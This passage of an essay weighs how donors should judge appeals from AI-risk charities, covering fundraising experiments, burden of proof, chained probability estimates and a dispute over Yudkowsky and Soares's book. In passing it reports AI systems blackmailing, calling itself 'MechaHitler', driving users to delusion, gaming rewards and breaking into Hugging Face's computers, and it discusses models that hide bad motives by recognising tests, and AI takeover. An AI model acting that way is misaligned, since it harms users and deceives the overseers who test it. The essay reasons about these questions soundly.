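Schneider's bind would disappear if honest appeals raised as much as misleading ones. The experiments suggest that candour sometimes reduces donations, though perhaps by less than fundraisers fear.

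Stating uncertainty does little damage to trust, at least on familiar subjects. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment, some with a range around the number and some with a verbal warning that it might be higher or lower. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, mostly after verbal warnings. So a charity with a numerical range should probably print it instead of writing "estimates vary". But official statistics have narrow ranges. The air-filter charity's highest guess was 1,000 times its lowest, and readers may well ignore a number with a range that wide.

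Evidence that a programme works doesn't always increase donations. In *The effect of effectiveness* (2017), Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood describe a test by Freedom from Hunger, an anti-poverty charity. All its letters told the story of a woman it had helped, and some added scientific evidence that the programme worked. On average the evidence made no difference. Among recent donors, however, those who had made large gifts became more likely to give, while those who had made small ones gave less. Karlan and Wood suggest that small donors give partly because it feels good, and that statistics spoil the feeling. Because the evidence favoured the charity, the experiment can't show how donors would respond to an admission of doubt.

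Christine Exley's *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (2016) comes closest to that question, and found that people used risk as an excuse to keep money for themselves. Exley first measured how much money for the American Red Cross each of about 100 Stanford students valued as highly as $10 for themselves. The students then chose between certain and risky payments. When both payments went to the charity, they disliked risk about as much as when both went to themselves. But they discounted a risky donation much more when the alternative was certain money for themselves, and they minded risk less when their own payment was risky and the donation was certain.

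A charity that says its project will probably fail gives every reader this excuse not to donate. It will lose donations from some people who would have approved of the gamble if their own money hadn't been at stake. Those losses hurt the people the charity hopes to protect, but hiding the risk would also take money from donors who have a good reason to refuse. Exley's results suggest that it would be better to ask people who have already decided to give the money away. Somebody choosing where to send this year's pledge is comparing charities, and so has much less to gain from an excuse.

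None of these studies tested appeals to fund work with a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and few of the donors in them gave thousands of dollars. A large fund could test the effect of stating such odds by sending half its supporters an appeal that includes them and half an appeal that doesn't. It would need a long mailing list, because at the response rates Karlan and List found, 1,000 letters of each kind would bring in about 18 gifts for one version and 22 for the other, a difference that could easily be luck.

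## How should listeners judge an appeal on its merits?

Both honest and manipulative appeals can raise money for good or useless projects, so listeners who have decided whether the fundraiser behaved well still have to decide whether the claims are right.

The speaker's identity matters more for some claims than for others. Suppose a man with no medical training says that checking airport passengers for fever won't stop a disease that spreads before people feel ill. Anyone can follow this reasoning, and it is as good from him as from a professor. But if he adds that a new virus spreads for three days before the fever starts, listeners can't confirm that by reasoning, so they should care a lot about how he knows. Most appeals contain both kinds of claim.

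### Four quick dismissals

AI risk's resemblance to science fiction is a reason to distrust vivid scenarios but not to rule out the danger, though some people dismiss it for that reason. A novelist can be right about the general idea and wrong about the details. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, three decades before anyone built one, but his bombs kept exploding for days. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for spending one of its three parts on a story about an imaginary AI called Sable. A reader can skip that part and judge the argument in the other two.

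Others say that the people raising the alarm resemble a cult. A close group that admires its leader and expects the end of the world may be bad at noticing its own mistakes, so agreement among its members is weak evidence. But the group's habits don't make the catastrophe less likely, since a doomsday sect and epidemiologists can both predict a plague. Barnett and colleagues make a more careful version of the charge that criticizes the argument itself. They call the book's method closer to theology than science because it relies on parables and long chains of abstract reasoning about ultrapowerful beings that nobody can observe. They also warn readers against dismissing Yudkowsky and Soares simply as religious leaders.

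A commenter under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay says that Yudkowsky routinely shows contempt even for people trying to help him. If so, his group's opinions are less reliable, because critics who expect insults stop offering corrections. Any argument that readers can check for themselves is unaffected.

A speaker's lack of credentials matters when a claim depends on expertise. A listener can check a self-taught theorist's description of how companies train AI models against a textbook, but needs someone qualified to read his mathematics if he says it will make a superintelligence safe. Karnofsky concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise on the chance of extinction from AI, so the lack of a degree is a weaker objection to claims about that chance than it would be in a dispute about vaccines.

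A speaker who is paid to make a claim may exaggerate or leave things out, but the payment doesn't show that the claim is false. In this dispute, both sides have something to gain. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, which works on automating jobs with AI and would probably lose business if governments did what MIRI asks. A listener who ignored everyone with a stake would have few informed people left to listen to.

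### Paying people to find arguments

Pay also affects which arguments a listener gets to hear. Suppose there are 50 good reasons to think a danger is serious and 50 to think it isn't. A charity pays ten people to spend years looking for reasons on its side, and they find 40. Nobody is paid to look for reasons on the other side, and a few bloggers find ten in their spare time. A listener who counts arguments will think the evidence favours the charity by four to one, when it is evenly balanced.

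This can happen even if all 40 arguments are sound and everybody is honest. Discounting them all wouldn't solve the problem, because a good argument is still good when somebody is paid to find it. Listeners would do better to compare the best arguments on each side and ask how hard anyone has looked for the opposing ones. A charity can help by paying a critic and publishing the critique.

The imbalance in paid advocacy can favour either side. AI companies can afford far more advocates than MIRI can. But among charities it usually favours giving, since almost nobody is paid to argue that donors should keep their money for another year.

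### When listeners have to trust the speaker

Listeners who can't check a claim can treat the speaker's credentials, interests and past accuracy as evidence about whether to believe it. They should also look for agreement from people with different interests.

Experts disagree strongly about AI, so one expert's opinion is weak evidence. Nielsen (2025) reviews the disagreement in *ASI existential risk* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He thinks many people wrongly dismiss the danger because they find it implausible that an AI would escape its makers' control. He is more worried that such systems would make it easier for people to create dangerous technologies. But he also thinks that much well-meant research on making AI do what people want is speeding up progress toward catastrophic capabilities. A charity that does such research could truthfully quote him as an expert who takes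 the danger seriously, although he might think its work makes things worse. Listeners should therefore check whether an expert supports the charity's remedy as well as its warning.

An appeal's merits also depend on the speaker when the speaker has chosen the evidence. Six true stories about AI systems misbehaving would be alarming if they came from a hundred tests, but much less so if researchers had searched a billion conversations to find them, and the stories would look the same in an appeal either way.

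A donor also has to judge whether an organisation can do the work, which is why Karnofsky asked the Singularity Institute for endorsements and achievements. This is a fair request rather than an attack on the arguer, because the donation would pay for the arguer's future work.

### Who has to prove what?

Sceptics often say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. They may mean that the claim is improbable, that its consequences would be enormous, or that it sounds like a scam. These are different complaints. Global warming has enormous consequences, but it was never improbable that adding carbon dioxide to the air would warm the planet, because physicists already knew that the gas traps heat. Listeners who suspect a scam should check the charity's accounts and its staff.

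The slogan applies better to the claim that one charity does far more good than the rest. Most charities don't, so listeners should doubt that claim at first, however likely they think the catastrophe is.

*Red-teaming existential risk from AI* argues that any estimate of existential risk from technology should start from zero, because the base rate of human extinction is zero. History is a good reason to start low, but no evidence could raise an estimate that started at exactly zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the strength of the evidence.

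A commenter on *I believe some AI doomers are overconfident* showed how easily people can shift the burden of proof. Without endorsing the idea, the commenter suggested the reverse of the post's complaint, that people who give humanity better than even odds of surviving the next 50 years are overconfident because so much could go wrong with every plan for survival. The commenter wrote that whoever chooses the baseline "is the sovereign", but still thought the burden lay with people who predict a catastrophe.

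It would be fairer to assign the burden of proof according to what each side is asking for. A fundraiser owes donors reasons to give, and a company that wants to build a system that might endanger everybody owes the public reasons to think it is safe. MIRI could be right that AI companies haven't justified what they are building without having justified its own appeal for money.

The main reply to the slogan is that action can be reasonable before there is strong evidence. A family buys a smoke alarm without any sign that its house will burn. A project that will probably fail can be worth funding if success would do enough good, but the donor needs some reason to think its chance of success isn't negligible. Smoke alarms are easy to justify because insurers know how often houses burn and engineers have tested the alarms.

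### May a critic reject the whole chain?

The argument for an AI catastrophe has several steps, and critics often find the conclusion incredible but can't say which step fails. Bentham's Bulldog was more careful in his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, giving a probability for each step. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, checked with him what the steps meant before replying. Each probability in the table is conditional on everything above it having happened.

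| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People build AI that could seize power | 90% |
| Ordinary training doesn't make it safe | 30% |
| Better safety methods don't make it safe either | 30% |
| Nobody catches it misbehaving and shuts it down in time | 40% |
| It is able to defeat humanity | 80% |

The chance of catastrophe is the product of the five:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026, or 2.6%

Even someone who gave each of the five steps a 90% chance would give the conclusion only 59%, and at 80% each, only 33%. A critic can therefore reasonably doubt the conclusion without refuting any single step. Putting a number on each step still helps, because other people can then see where they disagree.

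But multiplying probabilities can also mislead. Yudkowsky calls the error the "multiple stage fallacy", and Harms thinks Bentham's Bulldog committed it despite trying to avoid it. First, people don't adjust the later probabilities enough for the earlier steps having happened. If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, making it safe is probably harder than they thought, and better methods are also more likely to fail. Raising the third and fourth probabilities to 60% each would triple the result to 7.8%.

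A simpler example shows how large this error can be. Suppose AI safety is either easy or hard, with an even chance of each. Each of five safeguards has a 10% chance of failing if safety is easy and a 90% chance if it is hard. Someone who doesn't know which is true will give each safeguard a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying these five chances together gives 3%. The true chance that all five fail is about 30%, almost entirely because of the hard case.

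Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that intuition misleads people in the opposite direction. One low probability in the chain is enough to make the whole risk low, so low-risk worlds are more common than people expect. This is a good point if the doubts about each step are independent. If each safeguard independently had an even chance of being weak or strong, at least one of the five would be strong 97% of the time, and the risk would then be under 7%. A listener should therefore ask whether the same mistake could affect several steps before multiplying their probabilities.

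A chain may also leave out other routes to the same disaster. Bentham's Bulldog separately put the chance of disaster from people misusing AI at 8%, which would bring the total to around 10%.

Finally, people can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, because they tend to choose moderate probabilities for each one. Harms gives the example of surviving superintelligence for a century. Somebody who feels 99% is about right for each year will conclude that humanity has a 37% chance of surviving the century. If the same person divided the century into months and still chose 99% for each, that chance would fall to about 6 in a million, although nothing about AI had changed.

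A critic can also reject a chain of reasoning because its conclusion conflicts with something better established. A physicist can reject a perpetual motion machine without finding the faulty part, because the laws of thermodynamics rule it out. No law of nature rules out an AI catastrophe, so a general feeling that the conclusion is too strange is a much weaker reason to reject it. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* assigns probabilities to 11 steps, gets a 37.5% chance of doom, and then lowers it because it seems far too high. That may have been wise, but readers can't check the feeling as they can check the steps.

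People who expect a catastrophe also reject estimates without answering the premises behind them. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* thought an estimate of around 5% was much too low, but worried that it might be rude to call a careful analysis "just too wrong" without addressing its premises. If listeners accept this reply to a high estimate, they have to accept it to a low one too.

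The dispute over the size of the risk may matter less to a donor than it seems. Bentham's Bulldog put the risk at 2.6%, called that level of risk insane, and urged readers to consider working on AI safety. How much of the risk a dollar removes is more uncertain, so a sceptic about the charity should spend more time on that than on whether the risk is 3% or 30%.

### Refusing to be argued into it

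Some listeners can't find anything wrong with an argument and still refuse to act on it. Scott Alexander defended this refusal in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, whose books rewrote ancient history, and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct, and the same happened with the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He got out of this cycle by reading other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive but disagreed about, for example, whether Noah's Flood was a memory of the fall of Atlantis or of a change in the Earth's orbit.

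Alexander concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments about ancient history from bad ones, so he would believe the professors. He reasoned that if false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it's true. He thinks most people should treat strange ideas this way most of the time, because otherwise a clever salesman or extremist could talk them into anything.

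Usually, though, true claims are at least slightly more likely than false ones to have good arguments behind them. Suppose that 90% of true claims about new dangers and 60% of false ones come with an argument the listener can't refute. Hearing such an argument should raise the listener's confidence in a claim from 5% to about 7%. That is a small change, but a listener who never makes it won't notice when the arguments improve.

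Alexander acknowledges that dismissing strange arguments has a larger drawback. People who take them seriously are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but only they can discover that something everybody believes is wrong. If all donors refused to act on unfamiliar arguments, nobody would fund early work on a new danger. Society needs some people to investigate these arguments, but not every listener has to.

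This kind of refusal gives a layman good reason to keep his money, but it doesn't entitle him to call the danger imaginary. He should be equally unmoved by an ingenious argument that AI is bound to be safe. The policy works best where there is an established view to fall back on. Alexander trusts archaeologists about the Bronze Age, and doctors can wait for reviews that combine many studies, but a donor considering AI risk has no equally reliable consensus.

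### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

The dispute over Yudkowsky and Soares's book shows how a listener might apply all this. Barnett and colleagues take its central claim to be that current training methods will produce AI systems with preferences very unlike ours, and that these systems will kill everyone as a side effect once they are powerful enough. They want a theory that makes testable predictions about existing systems, but they don't require a superintelligence that kills people as proof.

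Barnett and colleagues say the chapter containing the book's main argument spends about 800 words on a dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 on an imaginary AI company, but describes almost no experiments. The book's online appendix lists six kinds of real AI misbehaviour, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, chatbots that drove users to delusion, and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare, and that blackmail and antisemitism are human vices, so these cases suggest human rather than alien drives.

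In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. answers that essay passage by passage. S.K. points to strange behaviour, such as the obsession with spirals that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed. Grok's outburst seems to have followed an ordinary instruction from its maker not to avoid politically incorrect claims, without anyone having to trick it. S.K. also argues that it would be little comfort if AIs had human drives, since humans supported the Nazis and committed genocide.

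A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay argued that a single person with overwhelming power would be dangerous, so an AI with that power could be dangerous even if its preferences were only different from ours, not alien. Another replied that this was no longer the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Both were right, and the essay could refute the book without refuting the first commenter's simpler worry, which is the one a donor should care about.

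The two sides disagree most sharply about how much an AI's good behaviour reveals about its motives. Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendliness is poor evidence, because the AI's makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning could make us suspect a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office of plotting to poison everybody. The comparison isn't very good, because we have long experience of people who bake, and the coworker hasn't been trained for months to seem generous.

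Friendly behaviour must be some evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has hidden bad motives. A safe model always passes a certain test, while a model with bad motives usually recognises the test and passes 90% of the time. If the model passes, the donor's estimate should fall to 9.1%. If the test were harder to recognise and a model with bad motives passed only half the time, the estimate should fall to 5.3%. Passing would be no evidence only if safe models and models with bad motives were equally likely to pass. They would then be equally likely to fail, so failing would be no evidence either. Yudkowsky and Soares treat bad behaviour as evidence, so they have to give good behaviour some weight.

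Barnett and colleagues also give too much weight to the fact that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everybody. S.K. replies that no known model could take over the world or survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by trying. If so, both theories predict that today's models won't try, so the lack of attempts doesn't favour either theory.

A correct prediction is good evidence of special insight only if other informed people expected something else. Some people credit MIRI with predicting the ways AI systems now misbehave, but a commenter on the essay pointed out that researchers had seen similar failures before MIRI existed. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a target but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

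They also disagree about whether AI training is like evolution. Nobody could have predicted from natural selection that people would love ice cream, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect similar surprises from AI. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution could change only the genes, while gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI models, directly adjusts every connection in the network. A commenter answered that developers write a fairly simple scoring rule and see what works, rather than choosing each adjustment, so they may have no finer control than evolution had. Researchers could test part of this by training increasingly capable models the same way and measuring how far each departs from its intended behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

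The remaining question is whether engineers can learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that safety methods have to work the first time anyone uses them on an AI strong enough to defeat humanity. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI, like Microsoft, is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They note that OpenAI made its models much more controllable by fixing problems as they appeared. S.K. answers with the *AI 2027* scenario, in which each new model is more dangerous than the last and people fail to notice because they can't read its reasoning. A scenario can show that gradual improvement might fail, but isn't evidence that gradual improvement will fail.

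Both sides could learn from how often models take harmful, unauthorised actions in situations their developers didn't prepare them for. A fall in that rate over several generations of increasingly capable models would support Barnett and colleagues, while a rise, or fixes that worked only in familiar tests, would support Yudkowsky and Soares. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which came after the essay, is some evidence for the latter view, though breaking into a company's computers is much less extreme than trying to kill everybody.

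Barnett and colleagues make a good case against the claim that extinction is nearly certain, but a much lower probability could still justify caution. S.K. points out that building superintelligence would be a bad idea even if it had a 20% chance of committing genocide and an 80% chance of creating a utopia. Donors also don't have to accept the claim in the book's title to fund research on the danger.

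### If you have an hour

Most donors won't read a book and its critics before giving $100. With an hour to spend, they could ask these questions, starting with the ones most likely to settle the matter quickly:

1. **What will the money pay for, and who will do the work?** Five minutes on the charity's website should be enough. If there is no clear answer, the donor can stop here.
2. **Which step matters most to the result?** Spend ten minutes writing the argument as a short chain, from the donation to the reduced risk, and look for the step with the least support.
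3. **What do the best critic and the best reply say about that step?** Give this 15 minutes, and ignore any criticism that concerns only the speaker's character.
4. **What am I taking on trust?** Spend ten minutes looking for someone who has checked those claims and doesn't depend on the charity for money or friends.
5. **What would the charity expect to see if it were wrong?** Ten minutes of searching, or an email, will often show whether it has an answer.
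6. **Would I still give if the weakest number were ten times worse?** Use the last ten minutes to compare the result with what the money would do elsewhere.

Many people will still be unsure after an hour. They can make a small gift and decide in advance what would lead to a larger one. A donor who gives $50 and reads next year's report can learn, at little expense, whether the charity does what it promises. But people like to be consistent, so having given once may make them less critical of the report.

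Donors can also make a gift conditional. Someone might pledge to give $1,000 to a charity if an outside specialist reviews its research favourably by June, and to a malaria charity otherwise. For a larger project, donors could put their money in escrow, so that they get it back if the charity doesn't raise enough to start. The donors would need a plan for the first six months and a way to tell halfway through whether the charity was following it. A small charity might need a week or two to write such a plan, so it is reasonable for a group of donors offering $500,000 to ask for one, but not for one person offering $50.

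If nobody has done a good review, donors can pay for one. Two hundred people giving $50 each would raise $10,000, enough for a few weeks of a specialist's time. The donors should choose the reviewer, agree on the questions beforehand and promise to publish the findings whatever they are.

Finally, a donor can give through a fund whose managers have time to compare many charities. This makes sense if the managers know more than the donor and would lose nothing by rejecting a particular group. The donor should ask how many applicants the managers turned down last year and whether they have ever stopped funding a friend's organisation. A fund that supports only AI safety can choose among AI safety charities, but it probably won't advise the donor to pay for bed nets instead.
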